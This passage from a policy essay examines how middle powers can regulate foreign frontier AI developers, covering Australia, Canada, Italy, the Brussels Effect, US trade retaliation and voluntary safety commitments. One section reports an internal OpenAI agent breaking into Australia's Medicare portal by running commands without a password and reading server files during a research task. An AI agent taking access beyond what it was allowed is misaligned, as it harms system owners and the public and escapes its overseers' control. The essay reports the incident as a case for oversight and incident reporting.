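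Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI, presumably because Japan's AI act treats AI as a whole. But a Japanese expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as an order to obey. The expert cited the security screening of telecommunications suppliers, which the government carried out through guidance that named no company, though everyone knew which supplier the government meant.

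Japan also sets conditions on the AI its government buys. Under a 2026 guideline, ministries are to check generative AI before they put it into service and again after a major update. The guideline binds only companies that supply the government, but they have to meet it to win a contract.

This is one expert's account, and it mostly describes companies that expect to deal with Japanese ministries for decades. An American developer with few government contracts has less reason to fear a ministry's displeasure. It might still worry about being named, since Japanese businesses could hesitate to buy from a company their government had criticised. South Korea's fines are so low that its law will probably also depend on companies' concern for their reputations, at least until the ministry there is willing to suspend a service.

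### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Australia had no general AI law when an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026 UTC (early on 19 June in Canberra). Almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, released on 23 November, show how officials learned of the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order.

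OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a health statistics agency and failed. It then turned to a portal for Medicare statistics and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

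OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which operates Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

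OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, the company had not found the incident in its own records, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell Australia. A legal reporting deadline could have removed most of the delay after OpenAI found the incident, but none of the delay before. Services Australia had not detected the break-in either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

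The Australian government could compel very little. A parliamentary committee can summon people in Australia but cannot enforce a summons in San Francisco, so a Senate inquiry sent Sam Altman and Dario Amodei written requests to appear (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026).

Criminal law was not much more promising. Australia's hacking offences generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says nobody intended it. In October the government was still considering whether the break-in violated Australian law.

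A joint parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend, but Kwon flew in and apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even if its information was incomplete, and would monitor its models more closely during training. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on this work and had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents.

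OpenAI had started reviewing its past tests after the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the review was not entirely Australia's doing. Australia's main gains were OpenAI's new notification practice and a senior executive's answers on the public record. Nobody outside OpenAI is required to confirm that the company follows the practice.

The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It was considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. Ministers plan to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

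The released messages also show that the government was in no hurry to publicise the break-in. On 18 September, staff in a minister's office worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The chief information security officer of Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Officials had practical reasons to wait, since they were still repairing the portal and checking its logs. But a host government whose own systems have failed may be as reluctant as the developer to discuss the failure.

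### What Canada asked of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over posts that included scenarios of gun violence. The company's software had flagged the account, and employees considered contacting the authorities, but OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible or imminent plan for an attack.

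Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa to explain how they decide which cases to report to the police, according to Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says*. He and three other ministers met them on 24 February and were disappointed that the company had offered no concrete changes. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly.

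OpenAI replied by letter two days after the meeting. It wrote that it had made its rule for contacting the police more flexible, so a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. It said that under the new rule it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. It promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

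Ottawa's pressure does not explain all of this. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the reporting rule "several months ago", but it would not tell reporters exactly when, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. But OpenAI made its promises about police contacts and returning users after the meeting.

In early March, Solomon spoke to Altman by video and announced that Altman had agreed to review older flagged cases under the new rule. OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this when BetaKit asked (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). A government can't hold a company to a promise when the two sides describe it differently and there is no written record of it.

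Checking the promises has also been slow. In April, Solomon announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's safety protocols, but on 30 April he said that the institute was still working out what it would receive, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. He wanted to see the information before regulating, because "hard cases make bad laws". That worry is reasonable, since a law that made companies report every violent conversation could lead police to investigate many novelists and teenagers. But waiting for the company's documents also let OpenAI influence how soon Canada could regulate it.

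In September, the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Seven months after the shooting, Solomon, the AI minister, had not known how extensive they were (The Canadian Press, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable when AI is involved in such a case (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

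### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Unlike Australia and Canada, Italy had a law with serious penalties, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act without going through another EU country's regulator. It ordered an emergency ban at the end of March. ChatGPT returned to Italy about four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

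The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not reported the March 2023 fault to the regulator, had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judges considered only the first ground, whether the Garante had authority to decide the case.

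Under the regulation, a company with its main EU establishment in one member state normally deals with that state's authority on all cross-border matters. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish OpenAI's earlier conduct. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case when OpenAI's status changed. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, which no court has yet judged.

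PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as proof of a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. A company can choose its regulator by choosing where to open an office, even after a case has begun. But the rule also spares companies from answering to every national authority about the same conduct, and many foreign companies had settled in Ireland long before ChatGPT existed. The more practical lesson for regulators is to act quickly, since the emergency ban led OpenAI to change its product within weeks, while the fine took 20 months and came too late to be valid.

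The ruling has little bearing on South Korea or Canada, whose national regulators don't have to hand a case to another country when a developer opens an office in that country. The Italian court questioned only whether Italy was the right member state to enforce European privacy law against an American developer, not whether the law applied.

### What each tool can reach

Publicity brought OpenAI's leaders into talks faster than any legal procedure. Kwon was in Sydney twelve days after Albanese spoke about the break-in, and Altman was on a call with Solomon less than two weeks after the Wall Street Journal's report. The company had customers in both countries and investors who read the news. It would also rather help to shape new laws than be surprised by them. But nobody can publicise an incident they don't know about, and in these cases the facts came from OpenAI itself or from American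 journalists. Publicity would also put less pressure on a company that has few customers in the country and does not plan to look for more.

A court can test both sides' evidence and make a binding finding, which publicity can't do. Developers can also go to court, and in Italy the developer won. A court's decision is hard to enforce if the company has no assets in the country. American courts generally won't collect another government's fines, but they often enforce foreign judgments that award damages to a private person. A Korean patient who won damages against a developer in Seoul might therefore be able to collect them in California, while the Korean ministry could not collect its 30 million won fine there. This gives middle powers a good reason to write clear rules on liability for what AI agents do. Korean critics say the AI Basic Act lacks such rules.

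Privacy law is the strongest tool most middle powers already have. It applies to foreign companies, and its experienced regulators can stop a service quickly, as Italy's did in 2023. Within weeks, South Korea's privacy commission got DeepSeek to change how it handled users' data. Privacy law also affects training, the stage that host states find hardest to influence, because developers train models on personal data. But it protects only personal data. In the Medicare case, an AI agent broke into a government server, but if OpenAI is right that its agent saw no patient records, a privacy regulator would have had little to investigate.

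A duty to report such incidents would fill part of that gap, and Australia could put one in its planned 2027 law. To improve on what Australia got in 2026, the law would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, require developers to search their own records for break-ins, and set a penalty larger than what OpenAI earns in half a minute.

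## What enforcement costs the host state

A larger fine helps only if a government is willing to impose it. A country that enforces a rule against a frontier developer can lose access to a leading model or face tariffs from the developer's home state. A government that fears these consequences may not enforce the rule, and if the developer knows this, it can ignore the rule.

### The company's options

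A developer that faces a new rule abroad can comply everywhere, comply only in that country, break the rule and risk a fine, or leave. Google and Meta responded differently to Canada's Online News Act of 2023, which required the largest platforms to pay news publishers whose articles they carried. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada but kept selling advertising there. An AI developer could make a similar partial exit by withholding its newest model while still selling older ones.

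The law professor Anu Bradford has described when companies choose to comply everywhere. She called this pattern the Brussels Effect in a 2012 paper and a 2020 book, because EU rules often change how companies behave in countries that never adopted them. She gives five conditions:

- The market is large, so leaving it is expensive.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
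- The rules are strict, so a company that meets them usually satisfies other countries as well.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules are, but investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Making one product for the whole world is easier or cheaper than making separate versions. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapt these conditions to the first draft of the EU's AI Act. They argue that the absolute size of the European market affects whether a company stays, while its size relative to other markets affects whether the company also sells the European version elsewhere. They also treat divisibility as a comparison between the costs of making two versions and making one. A company that makes two may have to split them early in development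 and maintain both, while a company that makes one must sell the compliant version to customers who may not want to pay for the extra safeguards.

They expected the effect to be strongest for products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. The draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, but they thought such models could still spread EU standards if developers found it hard to comply without fundamentally changing the model.

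Governments may also copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this likely for parts of the Act, but CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators apart from Peru, with Canada and Brazil still drafting similar rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope that the Act will become a global standard with a theory that treats it as one of several approaches governments can learn from. Bradford's effect on companies can occur without such copying, since they can follow EU rules in Canada whether or not Canada adopts them.

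### Whether a developer can comply only in Europe

An April 2026 article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that developers can fairly cheaply comply with AI rules in one market without doing so in others. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his comparison, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data to meet the EU's data protection law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full documentation and others the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself.

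Marie Victoire Iradukunda takes the opposing view in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, also summarised by Schwab and colleagues. The safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model, not to each finished product. Since a separate model for every market would be expensive, she expects companies that sign the Code to follow it worldwide.

European rules can make a model safer abroad without giving other governments any evidence that it is safer. If a developer tests whether its model will help with biological weapons and then retrains it to refuse, users in Nairobi get the retrained model too. But the developer sends its report on the test to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Kenyan government has no right to see it.

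Some safeguards are also easier to vary by country than a whole model is. In June 2026, Anthropic added a screening program to Fable 5 and chose to use it everywhere, though it could presumably have limited it to some countries. That choice supports Iradukunda's prediction about what companies will do, but the pressure came from Washington, and Anthropic could choose differently next time.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes that every developer give the EU's AI Office a standard summary of its tests, covering the model version, the testers' level of access, the methods they used and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the tests without repeating them. Using the same summary for several governments would also be cheaper for a company than preparing a different package for each. But the regulator would still need to receive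 the summary, either from the company or under an agreement with the EU.

### AI products that came late to Europe

Companies have often delayed AI products in Europe, but the best-known delays mostly ended within a year. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information. Google launched Bard there a month later, after adding new privacy controls and promising to report back to the regulator.

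Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The features reached iPhones there in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release. Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe, also in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it to postpone training models on Europeans' posts. Meta released a text-only version there in March 2025.

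Meta went further with its open-weight Llama models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming models for both images and text in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The Llama 3.2 licence that September denied the right to use those models to people living in the EU and companies based there, and the Llama 4 licence of April 2025 did the same. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models. A company can formally withdraw an open-weight model from a market just by adding a clause to the licence, although enforcing that clause is harder.

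All these decisions came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and privacy and competition law caused most of the delays, so they are weak evidence of how companies will respond to safety tests. The companies also gave their reasons while lobbying against the rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

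The think tank CEPS (2026) describes one scenario in which pressure over market access gradually leads developers of open models to release them more responsibly. This is plausible for a company that also sells services in Europe, but a developer that only publishes weights has less to lose.

### When the best model is hard to replace

The harm from a company's withdrawal depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheaper or open alternatives. If a hospital can summarise patient files almost as well with an older model, its government can tolerate losing the new one.

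Leicht expects the premium to become large in several areas. Companies with weaker AI may lose business to foreign competitors when margins are thin. Government offices may struggle to handle all the applications and legal challenges that other people produce with AI. Countries also need strong models to defend themselves against attackers whose models are stolen or nearly as capable. He admits that all this is uncertain and that not every task will require the best AI.

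In late November 2026, the best American models were well ahead of the best Chinese ones on general benchmarks. But according to Anthropic, less capable models could also find the software flaws that had worried American officials in June. The advantage of the best model can be large on one task and close to nothing on another, so a government needs to know which tasks its hospitals, banks and security services use it for.

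### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer earns a profit of €100 million a year in a host country that requires safety tests costing €30 million a year.

| The developer's choice | Cost of the choice | Profit left |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 30 for tests and 10 for later launches in other countries | 60 |
| Comply only in the host country | 30 for tests and 25 for a separate version | 45 |
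| Break the rule | A 50 percent chance of a fine of 120 | 40 |
| Leave | The whole local profit | 0 |

The developer does best by complying everywhere. If a separate version for the host country cost only 5, the developer would keep 65 by complying there alone, and users elsewhere would gain nothing. If the fine were 40 instead of 120, the developer would expect to keep 80 by breaking the rule. South Korea has this problem because its fines are so small, whereas the EU's maximum fine could far exceed a developer's profit from any one member state.

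The government can't observe these figures, so it has to guess. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer will leave, and a 20 percent chance that the home state will retaliate and cause a loss of 150. The tests are worth 50 to the country if the developer stays and complies, so their expected value is 45. The expected loss from retaliation is 30. Whether enforcement is worthwhile then depends on how much the country would lose without the model.

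| Loss if the model is withdrawn | Expected safety gain | Expected withdrawal loss | Expected retaliation loss | Net result of enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 30 | +10 |
| 150 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 300 | 45 | 30 | 30 | −15 |

The government should enforce the rule when the frontier premium is small. Once losing the model would cost more than 150, it should not enforce the rule, even though the developer would have complied. The threat of retaliation matters as much as the premium here. Without that threat, enforcement would still be worth 15 in the last row.

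A growing premium can also make the developer less likely to leave, because local customers will pay more for the model. If the chance of withdrawal in the last row fell from 10 to 4 percent, enforcing would be worth 6 again. But the premium has this effect only if the developer needs those customers. Leicht points out that a developer can redirect scarce computing power from one use or country to another. If it has a waiting list in Texas, it loses little by leaving Canada, however much Canadians would pay.

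The example also leaves out other countries. If the developer complies everywhere, those countries get safer models too, but the host state bears all the retaliation. One country may therefore decide against a rule that would be worthwhile for ten countries together, which is a reason for countries to pool their markets.

The safety gain would be the least reliable figure in any real calculation of costs and benefits. Officials can count lost sales and tariffs, but they have no good way to put a monetary value on a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe. That probably makes governments too reluctant to enforce.

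### How Washington has retaliated

The United States has several ways to penalize countries for their digital rules. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows it to investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump told his trade representative to consider such investigations into taxes on digital services. That August he threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that had digital taxes or rules for online platforms.

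Canada gave way fastest. It had planned to tax large technology companies at 3 percent of certain revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, Canada's finance department said the government would withdraw it, and the talks resumed. The United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent on 1 August, citing other reasons. The talks continued for about four months, until Trump ended them again in October over an advertisement by the government of Ontario.

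The EU resisted more. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules, as World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* recounts. In December, the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

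On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The others led organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. The department accused all five of trying to make American platforms censor Americans. Two of them worked for a German charity that advises victims of online abuse, so the risk extends beyond officials who impose fines.

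South Korea and Britain came under pressure through broader trade deals. In a joint statement with Washington in November 2025, South Korea promised that its rules for online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. Trump threatened higher tariffs anyway in January 2026, complaining that the Korean parliament had not approved the trade deal. In December 2025, the United States suspended a technology partnership with Britain, which had kept its digital services tax. News reports linked the suspension to wider trade disputes, including over food standards.

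| Host state | What Washington objected to | American pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Digital services tax | Ended trade talks | Canada withdrew the tax, and tariffs still rose |
| EU | Platform laws, taxes and fines | Threatened tariffs and an investigation, barred five people | The EU kept its platform laws and announced another fine on Google in July 2026 |
| South Korea | Platform rules and network fees | Sought promises in a trade deal | South Korea promised not to discriminate, and Trump later threatened tariffs over the deal's approval |
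| Britain | Digital services tax and other trade barriers | Suspended a technology partnership | Britain had kept the tax when the partnership stalled |

None of these measures punished a government for requiring a developer to test a model. The known American objections to AI safety rules were milder. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice, but the EU published the Code anyway.

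It is harder to tell whether American pressure led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. World Commerce Review concludes that public sources can't separate the effect of that pressure from genuine difficulties in applying the rules. European companies had also asked for a delay, and technical standards were late. The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which Washington would probably have removed first if it had dictated the changes.

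In one respect, the tariff threat also became harder to carry out in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The US can still impose tariffs under Section 301, but it must investigate first, which gives the other government time to negotiate. It can still impose visa bans and chip controls without much warning.

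### Leicht's case for working on access and use

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht tells AI safety campaigners that middle powers should stop trying to constrain American developers. He agrees with Iradukunda that developers can't realistically make a separate AI product for each market, but he is less hopeful about what follows. He thinks that if European conditions force a company to change how it develops its only model, Europe is in effect regulating American development, and Washington will treat it that way.

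He considers the EU's Code of Practice well designed but has doubts about what happens when a requirement becomes a real burden, since a developer can then ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight. He also questions whether the Code, given the effort that went into it, provides much more transparency than California's SB 53.

Leicht argues that the EU's data protection law spread because officials built it up before most politicians were paying attention. Companies had already changed their systems by the time opposition grew. AI is now a major political issue on both sides of the Atlantic, so he doesn't think the method will work again. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," he writes, and he expects little change under a Democratic president.

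He thinks trying anyway uses up influence that could help a country get reliable access to models, and makes safety look like a foreign project to American voters. He would rather middle powers prepare for misuse, protect workers and public finances, and build defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

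To secure access, Leicht recommends long-term agreements in which a country offers data centres in return for guaranteed use of leading models. Using several suppliers would protect the country against price rises and shortages. To prepare for a complete cutoff, he suggests secure national systems for the most sensitive uses and a less capable developer in an allied country as a fallback. He accepts that nothing can entirely remove the risk of a cutoff.

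### Where the argument is weaker

Leicht's argument fits South Korea and Canada better than the EU. A country with a small market risks a great deal if it threatens to exclude a developer over a rule the company might ignore. It can more reliably enforce duties on its own banks and hospitals. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly argues that countries without frontier developers matter most for how AI affects people's lives.

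But rules for users can't replace rules for developers. Schwab and colleagues point out that duties before and after a model's release serve different purposes. Rules for Australian users would not have stopped the Medicare break-in. Better defences, which Leicht would rightly recommend, might have stopped it, but the government would still have depended on OpenAI to explain what happened.

Leicht's comparison with SB 53 also undervalues what the EU has gained, since the AI Office can demand confidential material that California need not share with foreign governments. Developers kept selling in Europe after the office's first requests in August. This doesn't disprove Leicht's prediction, because answering questions is a small burden. The prediction will be tested when the Commission asks a company to delay or change a profitable model.

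There is also little evidence that restraint protects a country. Canada gave up its digital services tax and still faced higher tariffs. Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off countries with strict and lenient rules alike. A middle power that gives up its rules in return for access should therefore ask for a written commitment to that access, including notice before any interruption.

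The research organisation Forethought argues that a country can seek both access and constraints. It wants middle powers to insist on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, so that they keep their economic and military weight. They would then use that weight to ensure that future, far more capable systems refuse to help the United States or China overpower them. But if Leicht is right that countries without frontier models will lose influence, middle powers may have less to bargain with by the time they seek those constraints.

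A host state can reduce the risks of enforcement by choosing what it enforces first. A request for test results or a prompt incident report is easy for a developer to meet and gives it no good reason to leave. Washington would also find it awkward to punish a government for making such a request, since the White House accord of September 2026 already calls for six American companies to accept external auditors. An order to withdraw a leading model carries much higher risks, and a host state would need strong evidence of danger to justify them.

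## Agreements with the companies themselves

A middle power can also negotiate directly with the developers, without going through either home government. A company can agree within weeks to something that a parliament would take years to enact, and it can open its training and internal use of models to scrutiny, which the middle power's own laws hardly reach. But if the company changes its mind, the middle power usually cannot enforce the agreement.

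Some of these agreements are public promises that many companies make together at a summit. In others, one company lets a government's safety institute test its models, often before release.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). In February 2025 the British government added more companies, two of them Chinese (MLex, 2025). The 20 signatories then included three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

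Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish all this in safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

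The promise to stop is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one developer decides that a model is intolerable if it can help a beginner make a known pathogen, and another decides that a model is intolerable only if it can design a new one. Under the same promise, the first may have to stop years before the second.

The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also gives a special role to "home governments", those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Companies should take input from them on thresholds and share with them, as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. For OpenAI, that is the US government. OpenAI may also share these details with other "trusted actors", which could include the British or Korean institute, but it has not promised to. Britain and South Korea,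 which organised the commitments, therefore secured less for themselves than for the United States and China.

### How well the companies kept their promises

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 12 included all the leading American developers. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral, IBM and Samsung had not published one either, although METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

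The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety, found that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, although Z.ai's chief executive had signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Mistral ranked last, even though it is based in the EU and had signed the EU's Code of Practice. The grades are open to dispute because the institute campaigns on AI risk and some of its evidence comes from companies' own survey answers, but it is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework.

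The published frameworks are often too vague to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

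Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, triple the median, if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. They assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company might be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

The promise to stop has also weakened. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and turned several commitments, including one to consider pausing, into recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, but its promise not to develop or deploy a model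 whose risks stay too high made no exception for a company with competitors close behind.

Companies have kept promises to their home government unevenly too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten averaged 41 percent. So the largest developers, which matter most to middle powers, were the most likely to show that they had kept their promises.

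The Seoul commitments may have had their greatest effect through legislation. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both now call for safety frameworks like those the companies promised at Seoul. A few companies had published frameworks before the summit, but afterward legislators could point to a practice that the main developers had all accepted. This made it harder for the developers to call the same duty unworkable.

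No law has done this for the Chinese signatories, but many Chinese developers have signed a separate set of safety commitments from a domestic industry alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, 01.AI and DeepSeek among the first signatories, with DeepSeek's Chinese name translated literally. The signatories commit to researching frontier risks and sharing the findings publicly. A foreign government could remind DeepSeek of this commitment, although DeepSeek made it to a Chinese body.

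### What companies promised in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India announced the next set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Leading global developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket had joined them. The commitments are voluntary and have two parts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

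In the first part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies promise to share what India's IT minister called "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI (LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*). Governments could use these insights to plan jobs policy, for example. The second part covers testing models in more languages and local settings (Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

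Both parts deal with problems that the American and Chinese governments have little reason to solve. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, and a hospital in Seoul needs to know how well a model handles Korean patient files. Neither part commits a company to holding back a dangerous model, but these promises would be much easier for a developer to keep than a promise to stop training.

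Companies can also answer a questionnaire on their safety practices, which the G7 launched in February 2025. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so any government can read them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted substantive answers by June 2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted none.

### How the British institute tests models before release

Testing agreements give a government its own evidence. On the public record, the UK AI Security Institute has had more testing access than any middle power's institute. It began as the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, when four major developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models before release. But in April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

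Britain has since signed memoranda with individual companies. The first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dates from February 2025. It mainly covers the use of AI in public services and the economy, but also provides for joint research with the institute on security risks (CDO Magazine, 2025). OpenAI signed one that July and Google DeepMind in December.

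The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) describes the parties' "shared intent" and is not legally binding, according to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*. Google DeepMind's separate research memorandum with the UK AI Security Institute covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring how models reason (the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*).

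According to the Future of Life Institute's survey of the companies, Anthropic let the British institute test early versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it in 2026. The British institute simulated an attack on a company's network and looked for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. Its testers could read the model's full chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

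For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave some outside testers a version that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. This matters because someone testing the finished product can't easily tell whether the model is unable to write an attack or is refusing to. OpenAI also showed the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how it monitors conversations about biology.

The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. By the time outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended, OpenAI's own staff were already using the model widely, so the tests could inform the decision to release it but not the decision to use it inside the company. An agent without the usual safeguards broke into Australia's Medicare portal during that kind of internal use.

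OpenAI controls much of what the public learns about outside tests of its models. Testers need its approval to publish results of tests done before a model's release, and it has the final say over what goes into its own report on the model. Once the model is on sale, they can test it and publish without asking. Anthropic lets outside testers publish after it has reviewed their work, and it may remove parts. Some results stay private because the government prefers it. A detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could also help attackers.

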